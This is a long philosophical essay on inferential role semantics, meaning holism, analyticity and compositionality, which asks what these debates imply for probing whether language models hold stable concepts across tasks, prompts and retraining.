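Even within one task, a model may apply a concept to some cases and not others. In the grid puzzles of *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a model has to work out a rule based on a concept such as "above and below" and apply it to ten new grids. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%, and its average accuracy was a little over 60%. If it had solved either all or none of the grids in each task, the first two figures would both be near 60%. If it had the same independent chance of solving every grid, they would be about 100% and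 1%. The actual results fall between these two cases. However, the puzzles use grids rather than words, and a model that has the right rule can still draw the answer incorrectly.

### Similarity across three tasks

An older study varied the task more widely. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, took 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and estimated in three ways how similar they were to one another:

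- **Features.** People listed features of each thing, and raters then judged which features each thing had. Things with many shared features count as similar.
- **Triplets.** People chose which of two things was more like a third.
- **Ratings.** People rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

Suresh and colleagues turned each set of answers into a map on which similar things lie close together. They then calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map another map accounted for, and did the same with GPT-3's answers:

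| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

The human figures are striking because the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual "core" that changes little between tasks. They suggest that a language model may lack one because it computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text.

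The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3. Each human map combines the answers of a group, 18 people for the triplets and 10 for the ratings, which smooths out individual lapses. The human maps therefore show that a community's concepts are steady, but not how steady one person's are. Tools and reptiles are also so different that two maps can agree well just because both separate the two categories.

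GPT-3's low scores may also come from trouble with the rating scale. Its feature map accounted for 89% of the variation in people's ratings, while its own ratings accounted for only 51%. GPT-3's answers about features contained most of the information people used to rate the pairs, but its ratings from 1 to 7 reflected less of it. It looks more like GPT-3 had trouble using that information on the rating task than like its concepts changed.

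Most importantly, similarity judgments don't establish a concept's inferential role. Two people could both judge dogs to be very similar to cats and very different from hammers, even if one thought dogs and cats were mammals and the other thought they were reptiles. Only the feature task tests inferences directly. For example, the question "Are alligators ectothermic?" tests the inference from "is an alligator" to "is ectothermic" (cold-blooded). When GPT-3 listed features itself, it produced 786 concept-feature pairs, but when Suresh and colleagues asked it about all 17,400 possible pairs, it accepted 7,845. Some of those "yes" answers may be unreliable, but a test based only on the features a model lists would still miss most of those it accepts.

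GPT-3 is long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the three-task comparison on current models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) tests 77 open models, but only on triplets, so it cannot show whether their answers agree across tasks. When Suresh and colleagues had some models reason step by step, the maps agreed better in only some of those models, and never as well as people's.

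### Recovering a concept from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found much more stability. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description and supplies the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". Each prompt began with sample descriptions and their words. The base model LLaMA 3 70B gave the exact word 79.5% of the time with one sample and 89.5% with 24. Results were similar with other descriptions of the same concepts.

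They also tried to mislead the model by pairing the description they would ask about with a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often.

Naming a thing from its description is an inference, so the task directly tests one part of a concept's role, which is what the concept follows from. It does not test what follows from the concept or what the concept excludes. A model could infer "dog" from "a domesticated animal that barks" every time and still deny that dogs are mammals.

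Xu and colleagues also found that the pattern of similarities among the model's internal representations of concepts stabilized as they added samples. They present this as support for conceptual role semantics, but concede that models may not use these representations when they produce ordinary text. A follow-up by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, partly addresses this doubt. By altering the relevant part of the model's internal state, they showed that the model uses it to produce answers in the reverse dictionary task.

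Xu and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Suresh and colleagues. Xu and colleagues varied the samples and the descriptions but kept the task the same, whereas Suresh and colleagues varied the task. A single model could give steady answers in the first experiment and unsteady ones in the second.

### Retraining and other models

Evidence on whether a concept keeps its role when a model is retrained is limited and indirect. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, cites research on features extracted from a model's internal states, such as one that responds to mentions of dogs. The research found that only a fraction of these features reappear when the model is retrained from a different random start. But two models could encode dogs differently and still accept the same inferences about them. A direct test would give both models the same questions and compare which inferences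 they accept.

Similar encoding does not guarantee similar inferences either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared open models from several developers on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of models that gave different answers had internal representations at least as similar as pairs that gave the same answer.

In the errors Wu and Xiao collected, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 78% of the questions wrong that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. Both models may have fallen back on the same ordinary meanings, which would suggest that the words have similar roles in each, or some of the questions may simply have been hard. Counting how often the two models chose the same wrong option would help to decide between these explanations.

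## Fodor's argument from inferential role to holism

Comparing what two models infer from "dog" is only worthwhile if the word could have the same role in both. Fodor and Lepore set out an argument that, if role theorists are right about meaning, it almost never could:

1. A word's inferences make up at least part of its meaning.
2. No principled distinction separates the inferences that make up its meaning from those that do not.
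3. Therefore, all of a word's inferences make up its meaning.

The first premise is inferential role semantics. A role theorist might say that "dog" means dog partly because speakers infer "Rex is a mammal" from "Rex is a dog". But many speakers also infer that Rex barks and that he has an owner. The theorist would like to call these collateral beliefs about dogs, not part of what "dog" means. The second premise is that she has no good reason to draw the line between meaning and collateral belief there or anywhere else.

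Block (1993), who defends role semantics, explains in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* why it seems to lead to holism. The role theorist can't say that no inferences count toward a word's meaning, because then every word would have the same empty meaning. If she also can't justify counting only some inferences, she has to count all of them.

### Quine's attack on analytic truth

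The traditional way to draw the line relies on the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of meaning alone, and synthetic sentences, which are true partly because of how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives the examples "Ophthalmologists are doctors" and "Ophthalmologists are rich". Anyone who understands the first can tell that it is true, but judging the second also requires knowing something about what ophthalmologists earn. A role theorist could say that "Dogs are mammals" is analytic and "Dogs bark" is synthetic, and count only the inference to "mammal" as part of the meaning of "dog".

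*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) argued that nobody had explained this distinction. Quine accepted logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". He objected to how philosophers extended the idea to sentences such as "No bachelor is married". Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns this sentence into a logical truth, but the replacement is allowed only if the two expressions are synonyms.

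Quine then asked what makes two phrases synonyms. A dictionary can't settle this, because its author only reports which words people already use as synonyms. Another test is whether swapping the phrases ever turns a true sentence into a false one. In a simple language without words like "necessarily", "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" could pass this test because they apply to the same animals, even though they differ in meaning. The test can distinguish them in a language that contains "necessarily", since a creature with a heart does not necessarily have kidneys. But Quine thought this use of "necessarily" makes sense only to someone who already understands "analytic", so the explanation is circular.

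Quine also argued that experience never tests a sentence on its own. When a prediction fails, people can keep almost any belief by giving up others, and they could in principle give up any belief. For example, an early nineteenth-century naturalist might have said that bearing live young was part of what "mammal" meant. Zoologists later confirmed that the platypus lays eggs, and they still call it a mammal. They may have discovered a new fact about mammals, or they may have slightly changed the meaning of "mammal". If Quine is right, there is no principled way to decide between these descriptions.

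The same problem arises for "Dogs are mammals." A theorist could make the sentence analytic by defining "dog" as a mammal of a certain kind, but she would have to show that this definition gives the word's meaning and isn't just a true description of dogs.

### What would follow from holism

If every inference counts toward a word's meaning, a small difference between two speakers spreads through their whole vocabulary. In *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, Jackman gives the example of Peter, who infers "tends to like cheese" from "is a dog", and Roger, who does not. According to the holist, they mean different things by "dog". Both would infer "is not a dog" from "is a building", but since "dog" means something different to each, they are making different inferences. So they also mean different things by "building", and by every word they connect to "building".

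Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, call this the "total change thesis", a name they take from the philosopher Peter Pagin. The thesis holds only if a chain of connections links every word to every other. They point out that a language with fewer connections could still be unstable enough to be a problem.

According to the instability objection, if holism is true, any change of belief changes every meaning, which would make it impossible to change one's mind. Suppose a woman believes that golden retrievers make good guard dogs, and then stops believing it. Her inferences from "golden retriever" have changed, so the phrase now means something else. The claim she now rejects is therefore different from the one she used to accept, so she never rejected her old belief.

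Two people could not disagree about guard dogs either, because the claim one accepted would not be the claim the other denied. They could hardly agree, since they would surely differ about something else connected to dogs. And nobody could tell anyone anything new, because a listener would understand a speaker perfectly only if she already shared all of the speaker's beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if holism is true, people can repeat inferences they have already made but can never validly draw a new one. This is especially awkward for a theory based on inference. Suppose someone first infers that Rex, being a dog, must be warm-blooded. Her new belief changes the role of "dog", so the word has one meaning in her premise and another in her conclusion, and an argument whose key word changes meaning is invalid.

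Holism would also be a problem for psychology, because psychologists explain behaviour with generalisations such as "People who believe that a dog is about to bite them back away". If no two people have the same concept of a dog, they can't share this belief, and the generalisation covers at most one person. According to *Two-Factor Theories, Meaning Holism, and Intentionalistic Psychology*, Fodor argued in his book *Psychosemantics* that this would be fatal to any psychology that explains behaviour by what people believe and want.

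Fodor and Lepore call these consequences outlandish but admit that a determined role theorist could accept them. Pessin (1995) comes close in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, where he grants that holism has these problems in principle but argues that it avoids them in practice. Most people would find the consequences a good reason to reject holism, since learning how many elephants live in the Seattle Zoo doesn't seem to change what "elephant" means. But the consequences count against inferential role semantics only if the theory leads to holism.

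### Problems with the argument

One doubt is whether Quine's attack supports the second premise. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, finds three things that Fodor and Lepore might mean when they say there is no distinction between analytic and synthetic:

| What the claim might be | Boghossian's reply |
|---|---|
| Meaning alone never makes an inference valid. | Anyone who thinks words have definite meanings must reject this. |
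| Meaning alone makes some inferences valid, but nobody can know this without investigating the world. | This may be true, but role semantics does not require such knowledge. |
| A speaker never has to accept any particular inference in order to mean what she does. | This simply denies role semantics, so it cannot serve as an argument against it. |

Fodor and Lepore themselves give an example that supports the first reply. In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), they imagine a speaker who has learned to say both "dog" and "shmog" in response to exactly the same things. On a simple word-to-world theory, the two words are synonyms for her, which makes "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" analytic. So even the rivals of role semantics imply that some sentences are analytic.

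Boghossian also argues that a constitutive inference, one that a speaker must accept for a word to have its meaning, does not have to be analytic. A theorist might decide that nobody means dog by "dog" unless she is prepared to infer "animal" from it. This condition requires speakers to treat the inference as valid, but it does not make the inference valid, let alone valid purely because of meaning. So even if Quine was right about analytic truth, something other than analyticity could distinguish constitutive inferences from the rest.

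However, nobody has found that line. Boghossian says in *Inferential Role Semantics and Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* that everyone in the debate agrees on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the analytic/synthetic distinction remains controversial, though philosophers have become more hopeful about it in recent decades.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is also doubtful. Fodor and Lepore admit that the argument is a slippery slope, and that such arguments often lead from true premises to false conclusions. There is no principled line between tall people and everyone else, but this doesn't mean that everybody is tall. Similarly, some inferences might make up the meaning of "dog" and others might not, even if nobody can say exactly which ones do.

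Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, accepts this reply but thinks that role theorists still have to explain why the inference from "dog" to "likes cheese" is no part of the meaning of "dog". Yen points out that an inference could help to determine a word's meaning even if dropping it leaves the meaning unchanged. Force, for example, depends on both mass and acceleration, yet accelerating 2 kilograms at 3 metres per second squared takes the same force, 6 newtons, as accelerating 3 kilograms at 2 metres per second squared. So role theorists need a reason to exclude the inference other than that someone could drop it and still mean dog.

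Fodor and Lepore go further and say that their argument for holism is unsound. If there is a distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences, the second premise is false. If there isn't, they think the first is false, because only analytic inferences could combine the way word meanings combine in phrases, a claim they argue for separately.

Fodor and Lepore still use the argument against role theorists because neither result helps the theory. Either the theorist has to defend a distinction that, they say, practically everybody had given up by 1991, or she has to abandon the idea that inferences constitute meaning, which is what Fodor recommended. The argument is therefore strongest against someone who accepts role semantics and also agrees with Quine, as many philosophers did. A theorist who thinks that Quine was wrong, or that constitutive inferences need not be analytic, can reject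 it, but she still has to say which inferences are constitutive.

### How different roles could give the same meaning

The instability objection also assumes that if a word's meaning depends on all of its inferences, changing any one of them must change the meaning. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, denies this. He compares meaning to a final grade that depends on all of a student's exams, quizzes and homework. If the exam and the homework count equally, a student with 90 on the exam and 70 on the homework gets the same grade as a student with 80 on both. A few more points on one quiz might not change a student's grade.

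Jackman calls holism "radical" if every difference in belief produces a difference in meaning, and "moderate" if many patterns of belief can produce the same meaning. Only radical holism makes meaning unstable.

His example of moderate holism draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this theory, "dog" refers to whatever set of things makes as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible, with her most central beliefs counting for more. Every belief she has about dogs helps determine what the word refers to. But if she stops believing that dogs like cheese, the set that best fits her remaining beliefs is still the set of dogs, so the word still refers to dogs.

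The theory also allows for mistakes. Jackman imagines that he regularly calls salamanders "lizards". Those statements would be true if his word "lizard" covered salamanders too. But he also believes that all lizards are reptiles and that he means what zoologists mean by the word, and these beliefs are more central. So his word does not cover salamanders, and he is wrong to call them lizards.

Not every role theorist can use this reply. Jackman distinguishes five claims about meaning and role, ranging from the claim that a word has its meaning because of its role to the claim that its meaning is its role. If the meaning is the whole role, any change in the role changes the meaning. Jackman concedes that theorists who identify the two may be stuck with unstable meanings unless they can say which inferences count toward meaning. Hartry Field's probabilistic definition of a role has this problem.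 Theorists who say only that role determines meaning can accept Jackman's reply, but they then have to say what meaning is. In Jackman's example it is reference, which brings the theory closer to the word-to-world view.

Another reply, from followers of Brandom, is that the meaning of "dog" depends on the inferences people ought to draw from it. These vary much less than the inferences people actually draw, so meaning would be more stable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that some correct inferences depend on facts that can change. If platinum costs more than gold, people ought to infer "costs less than platinum" from "is gold", but a change in prices should not change what "gold" means. The Brandomian reply also makes probes less useful as evidence about meaning, because they record which inferences a model accepts, not which ones it ought to accept.

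### Whether a failed item shows a different meaning

Suppose a model denies that golden retrievers are mammals. This could be a mistake about the animals or an unusual use of a word, as with calling coyotes "dogs". Quine explains why we can't tell which from a single answer. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently or if "killed" meant "begat". The truth of a sentence depends on both its meaning and the facts, so whether someone accepts it depends on both what she means and what she believes.

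More questions can help. If the model says golden retrievers have hair and feed their young on milk, its beliefs about the animals look normal and the trouble is probably with "mammal". If it says they have scales and lay eggs, it either has very strange beliefs or means something else by "golden retriever". None of these answers is conclusive, because each also depends on both what the model means by its words and what it believes.

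People sometimes conclude that a speaker has lost a concept. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Stich describes Mrs. T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. She could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was alive or dead, whether an assassinated person dies, or what dying is. Almost everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

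If Mrs. T had forgotten only the year of the assassination, nobody would have said this. So people seem to treat some inferences as more important than others, even if they can't give a rule for which ones. This is some evidence against the second premise, although it might show only that she had lost too many inferences, whichever ones they were. Either way, a model would be in much the same position as Mrs. T if it failed nearly every item about dogs, but not if it failed only one.

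### Why passing every item would not be enough

If a concept's meaning is its whole inferential role, a single real difference between two models' roles gives them different concepts. No number of matching answers can show that they share a concept. Suppose two models agree on 1,000 inferences that a tester picked at random from all those they might make about dogs. She can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of the rest. But if there are a million such inferences, that still allows nearly 3,000 disagreements.

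A radical holist wouldn't need to run the test. Two models with different training will almost certainly disagree about something, so she could say in advance that they do not share the concept dog, or any other concept. The same is true of one model in two settings if the tester treats its answers in each setting as a separate role. The tester could still measure how much two roles overlap, but could not find that they were the same.

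Moderate holism avoids this result, because two models could disagree about whether dogs like cheese and still mean the same by "dog". But a tester would need to know which differences matter, and Jackman's reply gives no way to identify them. Without that, she can't tell whether two models that draw different inferences also differ in meaning, just as someone who has all of two students' marks can't tell whether their grades differ without knowing how the teacher turns marks into grades.

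If molecularism is true and only a few inferences make up the meaning of "dog", a finite probe could in principle test all of them. For example, if the meaning depended only on the inferences to "animal" and "mammal" and the exclusion of "reptile", a tester could check these three in many wordings. Whether a probe can show that two models share a concept therefore depends on whether only some inferences make up a concept's meaning, which is the question Fodor and Lepore raised against role theorists.

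### Contradictions between separate prompts

Suppose a model says in response to one prompt that a golden retriever is a mammal, and in response to another that it is not. A tester would normally score this as a contradiction, which assumes that "golden retriever" and "mammal" mean the same in both answers. If they don't, both answers could be true, just as a cook and a botanist can give opposite answers about whether a tomato is a fruit and both be right, because they use "fruit" differently.

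A role theorist who tests whether a word's role is stable can't assume that its meaning is stable. If a model's answers to two prompts about mammals seem to conflict, a radical holist would say that they give "mammal" different roles, and therefore different meanings, so the model hasn't contradicted itself. On this view, answers from separate prompts could never be inconsistent, just as no two people could ever disagree.

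The rules that Richardson and colleagues apply to separate queries depend on the same assumption. Their negation rule, for example, requires "dog" to mean the same after "A golden retriever is a" and after "A golden retriever is not a". A low score shows that the model's predictions do not follow the word's pattern in English. To conclude that the model is inconsistent, the tester must also assume that the word's meaning stays the same across the queries.

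The assumption is usually reasonable. "Golden retriever" has no common second meaning, and neither sentence suggests an unusual one. A word-to-world theorist can also say that the phrase refers to the same dogs in both prompts, whatever the model infers about them. A role theorist can't appeal to reference unless she first explains how roles determine it. She could check whether the model's other inferences about golden retrievers stay the same across the two prompts. But that would show sameness of meaning only if sharing part of a role is enough, which a radical holist denies.

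Asking both questions in one prompt makes the problem less serious. Speakers normally keep to one sense of a word within a conversation, so if the model answers "yes" to "Is a golden retriever a mammal?" and then "no" when the question is rephrased, a change of meaning is a less likely explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theoretical reason for this from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who thinks only some of a person's beliefs matter to what she means in a given conversation. If someone offers sugar with coffee, it matters that both people think sugar is sweet, but their other beliefs about sugar are irrelevant. So they can mean the same thing by "sugar" in that conversation, even though the word's full inferential role is different for each of them.

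Asking both questions in a single prompt does not remove the problem completely, because a strict holist could say that the meaning changed between the two answers. The model's first answer also becomes part of the text it is continuing, so it may give a matching second answer only because the first one is there. And the test now measures only consistency within one conversation, which doesn't show whether the role of "mammal" stays the same from one conversation to another.

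### Treating the whole model as the role

A tester could also define a role so broadly that it never changes. Until its developers change it, a model is a fixed function from texts to probabilities for the next token. If the role of "dog" includes the probabilities the model gives to every possible answer to every question about dogs, after every possible earlier text, then the role is the same from day to day and the same in a quiz as in a story. Even if the model called dogs reptiles after every long conversation about lizards, that would be part of its role for "dog". No probe would be needed to show that this role was stable until someone retrained the model.

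A definition of inferential role that includes every possible circumstance can hide a large change in how someone actually thinks, as Stich's discussion of Mrs. T shows. He considers a theory on which a belief is a sentence stored in the mind, and what matters is how it would interact with other sentences if they were there. Suppose Mrs. T's illness erased her other beliefs but left "McKinley was assassinated" in place. If someone restored the others, the sentence would interact with them as it always had. The theory therefore implies that she still believes McKinley was assassinated, although hardly anyone would say she does.

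A more useful test holds q fixed and varies c. The role of "dog" is stable if f(c, q) stays roughly the same when the earlier text changes in ways that should make no difference. For example, an earlier conversation about lizards should not change the answer to whether a golden retriever is a mammal. But the answers should change if the user says that "dog" will mean any pet, which changes the word's meaning, or that Rex hatched from an egg, which changes what it is reasonable to believe about Rex. So to decide which changes should make no difference, the tester again has to separate meaning from belief. She can do this without a general theory in clear cases like these, but borderline cases will be harder.

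Retraining causes the opposite problem. It changes f at least slightly, so if a word's role is the whole function, even a trivial update gives "dog" a new role. Language models represent words as points in a space with many dimensions, and retraining can move all of the points. Grindrod and colleagues call this absolute instability. They distinguish it from differential instability, which is change in the distances between points, and argue that only differential instability matters for communication. Rotating a map, for example, changes every town's coordinates but not the distances between towns.

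Grindrod and colleagues built two small models and tracked both kinds of change as they added text. They found that words people use often and consistently changed less than others, which suggests that "dog" would be more stable than a rare word. But they measured distances between words, and these distances, like similarity judgements, do not show which inferences a model accepts.

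## Picking out the inferences that fix meaning

A role theorist can avoid holism by saying that only some of a word's inferences fix its meaning. For example, the inference from "dog" to "mammal" might count, while the one to "has an owner" might not. Fodor and Lepore argue that role theorists have to say something like this, but can't do so without undermining their theory. Their argument is about how the meanings of words combine in phrases.

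### Why whole roles do not combine

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a phrase is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. It explains how people can understand sentences they have never heard, and why a language that can express "The dog chased the cat" can also express "The cat chased the dog". Fodor and Lepore treat the principle as non-negotiable, and in *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away* they call it the "sovereign test" for theories of word meaning.

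The principle does not apply to idioms or to phrases that work like names. A Labrador retriever with a golden coat is golden and a retriever, but not a golden retriever. The argument therefore needs an ordinary phrase, such as Fodor and Lepore's "brown cow".

Suppose a farmer believes that brown cows are dangerous. She then infers "dangerous" from "brown cow", and that inference is part of the phrase's inferential role for her. She also infers "animal" from "brown cow" because she infers it from "cow", and "not green" because she infers it from "brown". But she does not infer "dangerous" from either word alone. That inference comes from her belief about brown cows. If the meaning of "brown cow" depends only on its parts, and its whole role also depends on her beliefs, then its meaning cannot be its whole role.

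Fodor and Lepore think the same problem arises if roles consist of probabilities, as Hartry Field defines them. A region might have 1,000 cows, 10 of them brown, and 1,000 brown things in total. If nine of the brown cows are dangerous and nothing else is, then a cow has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, and so does a brown thing, but a brown cow has a 90% chance.

These numbers do not quite prove the point. Block asks why a formula could not turn two low probabilities into a high one. But a second region shows that no formula would work in general. It has the same numbers of cows and brown things, but its brown cows are all harmless, while nine of its other cows and nine of its other brown things are dangerous:

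| Region | Danger, given a cow | Danger, given a brown thing | Danger, given a brown cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Second | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |

A formula cannot give both 90% and 0% for the same two inputs.

### Three claims that conflict

A role theorist could respond by counting only analytic inferences, the ones that are good because of meaning alone. These seem to combine properly. If "cow, so animal" is analytic, then so is "brown cow, so animal", and the farmer's inference to "dangerous" drops out. But this response relies on the distinction between analytic and synthetic that Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore conclude that nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims:

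- A word's inferential role gives it its meaning.
- Meaning is compositional.
- There are no analytic inferences.

A theorist can keep any two of inferential role semantics, compositionality, and the denial that any inferences are analytic, but must give up the third. Fodor and Lepore will not give up compositionality, which leaves a choice between defending analytic inferences and abandoning inferential role semantics.

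Fodor and Lepore admit that compositionality itself makes some inferences analytic. If the meanings of "brown" and "cow" combine to give the meaning of "brown cow", the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" is surely good because of meaning. But this inference just repeats a word from the phrase. It gives no reason to think that the inference from "cow" to "animal" is analytic, and a role theorist needs inferences like that one to distinguish the meaning of "cow" from the meanings of other words. She could say that "animal" is a hidden part of "cow", so that this inference also repeats a part. Fodor and Lepore reply that this assumes "cow" has a definition, which Quine's arguments put in doubt.

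Some cognitive scientists hope that a graded distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences will be enough, with "cow, so animal" being more analytic than "cow, so gives milk". Fodor and Lepore do not claim to have refuted this, but they point out that if meaning consists of analytic inferences and being analytic is a matter of degree, then compositionality is a matter of degree too. A speaker who knew the words of a new sentence would then only "sort of" understand it.

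Their argument also has a limit that matters for testing. Suppose the farmer believed that all cows are dangerous. She would then infer "dangerous" from both "cow" and "brown cow", just as she infers "animal" from both. Yet their being dangerous would still seem to be something she believes about cows, not part of what "cow" means. Any inference that a speaker treats as having no exceptions will carry over from the word to the phrase in this way. An inference with exceptions may not carry over, as when a speaker infers "four legs" from "dog" but not from "three-legged dog". Checking which inferences carry over from "dog" to "brown dog" therefore separates strict inferences from loose ones, but does not yet separate meaning from belief.

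### Block's reply: put the belief into the word

Block replies that the farmer's belief can be part of the role of "cow". If she infers "dangerous" from "brown cow", she also infers "dangerous if brown" from "cow". Once the role of "cow" includes that inference, the role of "brown cow" depends only on the roles of its parts. (Block's own example is "rattling snake".)

He answers the argument about probabilities in the same way. On Field's definition, the role of "This cow is dangerous" includes its probability given every other sentence, not just the single figure of 0.9%. Given "This is brown", the probability is 90% in the first region and 0% in the second. The sentence about the cow therefore has a different role in each region, so the two regions do not show that the same parts can produce different wholes.

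To show that whole roles can be compositional, Block describes how to construct them. The role of a sentence is a pair of sets, the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead from it. The role of a word is the collection of the roles of all the sentences it appears in. To get from the role of "dog" to the role of "Rex is a brown dog", one finds that sentence in the collection.

This satisfies the definition of compositionality, but only because the role of "dog" already contains an entry for every sentence about dogs. It does not explain how someone with a limited memory understands a new sentence. Block accepts this. He distinguishes semantic compositionality, which requires only that the parts determine the whole, from psychological compositionality, which concerns how people represent the parts and combine them. Only the psychological kind explains how people understand new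 sentences, and he thinks a theory of meaning need not provide it. He is right that other respectable theories of meaning do not provide it either. But Fodor and Lepore insisted on compositionality because it explains how people understand new sentences, and Block's version does not explain this.

In their 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore object that if every inference belongs to a word's meaning, then every inference is analytic, which they call "perfectly mad". One of Block's two answers is that they assume what they need to show. Whether "dangerous if brown" belongs to the meaning of "cow" is exactly what holists and their critics disagree about, so calling the holist's view mad is not an argument against it.

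The other answer relies on his division of meaning into a role inside the head and a relation to things outside it. Analytic sentences have to be true, and a role on its own is neither true nor false. Block borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen White, in which water is rare on another planet and most of what people there call "liquid" consists of slippery grains of solid. The sentence "Water is a liquid" is false when they say it and true when people on Earth say it, though it has the same role for both. So even an inference as central as the one from "water" to "liquid" can belong to a word's role without being analytic.

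The division also lets Block explain disagreement. Suppose someone says that toads cause warts and later denies it. The role of "toad" has changed for her, but the word still refers to toads, so she is denying what she said before. Block can therefore accept that roles are holistic and still hold that people change their minds. The drawback is that roles then contribute nothing to explaining disagreement, which depends only on sameness of reference. He also admits that nobody has yet worked out a theory of this kind in detail.

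It makes little difference to a tester whether the inference to "dangerous" belongs to the phrase "brown dog" or the word "dog". The questions "Rex is a brown dog. Is he dangerous?" and "Rex is a dog. Is he dangerous if he is brown?" test the same inference. The distinction matters only when she decides what to count as the role of "dog". If she follows Block, that role includes every inference the model makes about brown dogs, old dogs and every other sort of dog, so no finite set of questions can cover it.

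### Boghossian's reply: what denying analyticity involves

Boghossian agrees with Block that whole roles can be compositional. But he thinks holism has enough other problems that a role theorist should count only some inferences as fixing meaning, so he defends that option against Fodor and Lepore.

He argues that anyone who believes in definite meanings has to accept some analytic inferences. If words have definite meanings, there is a fact about whether "vixen" and "female fox" mean the same. If they do, then "She is a vixen, so she is a female fox" is analytic in the sense that Quine criticised, because swapping the synonyms turns it into an inference that is valid by logic alone, as with "bachelor" and "unmarried man". Someone who denies that there are any such inferences has to say that no two expressions ever mean the same, which is hard to believe if there are facts about what they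 mean.

Boghossian (1994), in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, says that if there were no analytic inferences, every theory of meaning would be false, including the word-to-world theory that Fodor and Lepore prefer.

This is a good reply to the argument as Fodor and Lepore state it, but it does not help much with "dog". The argument about vixens works for pairs of synonyms, and "dog" and "mammal" are not synonyms. Boghossian explicitly leaves aside one-way inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "mammal". His argument makes it likely that some inferences are analytic, but it does not show that this is one of them.

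His distinction between constitutive and analytic inferences is more useful here. Suppose a speaker must accept the inference from "dog" to "animal" to mean dog by "dog". Then she must also accept the inference from "brown dog" to "animal" to mean brown dog by "brown dog". This would hold even if dogs turned out not to be animals, because it concerns what she must accept rather than what is true. A core of constitutive inferences could therefore be compositional without being analytic, so a role theorist who believes in such a core can accept compositionality and still agree with Quine about analytic truth.

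She still lacks a way to identify the core. Boghossian allows that there may be none, but says analyticity would not be the reason.

### Brandom's reply: lawful inferences, or all of them

*Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (Brandom, 2007) discusses two ways to say which inferences fix meaning. One comes from Sellars, who counted the inferences that would still hold if things were different. Copper melts at about 1,083°C, and if the coin in someone's pocket were copper, it would melt at that temperature too. So the inference from "copper" to the melting point is part of the concept of copper. Even if all the coins in the pocket happen to be copper, a nickel coin would not turn into copper if it were put there, so the inference from "in the pocket" to "copper" is not part of any concept.

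This criterion would exclude some inferences about dogs, such as the one from "is in the kitchen" to "is a dog" in a house where only the dog is allowed in the kitchen. But it would include many that seem to be about the world. For example, chocolate is poisonous to dogs wherever they are. On Sellars's criterion, the inference from "dog" to "chocolate could poison it" would therefore be part of the concept dog, and the vets who discovered the effect would have changed it. Brandom accepts this sort of consequence. He says that people who are wrong about the laws of nature are also using the wrong concepts.

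Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, find this incredible. They say that scientists who measured the specific gravity of water learned something about water and did not start studying something else. They also argue that the criterion lets in inferences that no law supports. For example, if a train was due at six, it would have arrived by now had it been on time, but this inference is not part of the concept of a train. A defender of Sellars could restrict the criterion to inferences backed by laws of nature, which would exclude the train example but not solve the problem about water.

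Brandom takes the other way and counts every correct inference, including those that depend on how the world is. Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, had already objected to this. One of Brandom's examples is the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon". They say that whether this inference is good depends on the laws of meteorology, not on any rule of language. If having a concept meant mastering all such inferences, then "only God has any concepts". Brandom answers that speakers can be committed to inferences they do not know about. A speaker shares the concept copper with a metallurgist because the same standards apply to both, even though they would draw different inferences.

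To explain how the meanings of phrases depend on their parts, Brandom starts with whole sentences and works back to words. Two words make the same contribution to the sentences they appear in if swapping them never turns a good inference into a bad one. Once he has sorted words this way, he can use their contributions to work out the roles of new sentences. But he agrees with Fodor and Lepore that some inferences do not come from what each word contributes separately. For example, "This apple is ripe" and "This apple is a Macintosh" together support the inference that the apple is red, but neither does alone.

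Brandom makes a stronger claim about words such as "not" and "and". As Fermüller and Hafner (2022) explain in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, he accepts that his theory is not compositional, because the meaning of a complex sentence depends on more than its parts. But he says it is still recursive, meaning that one can work out the roles of complex sentences step by step from those of simpler ones.

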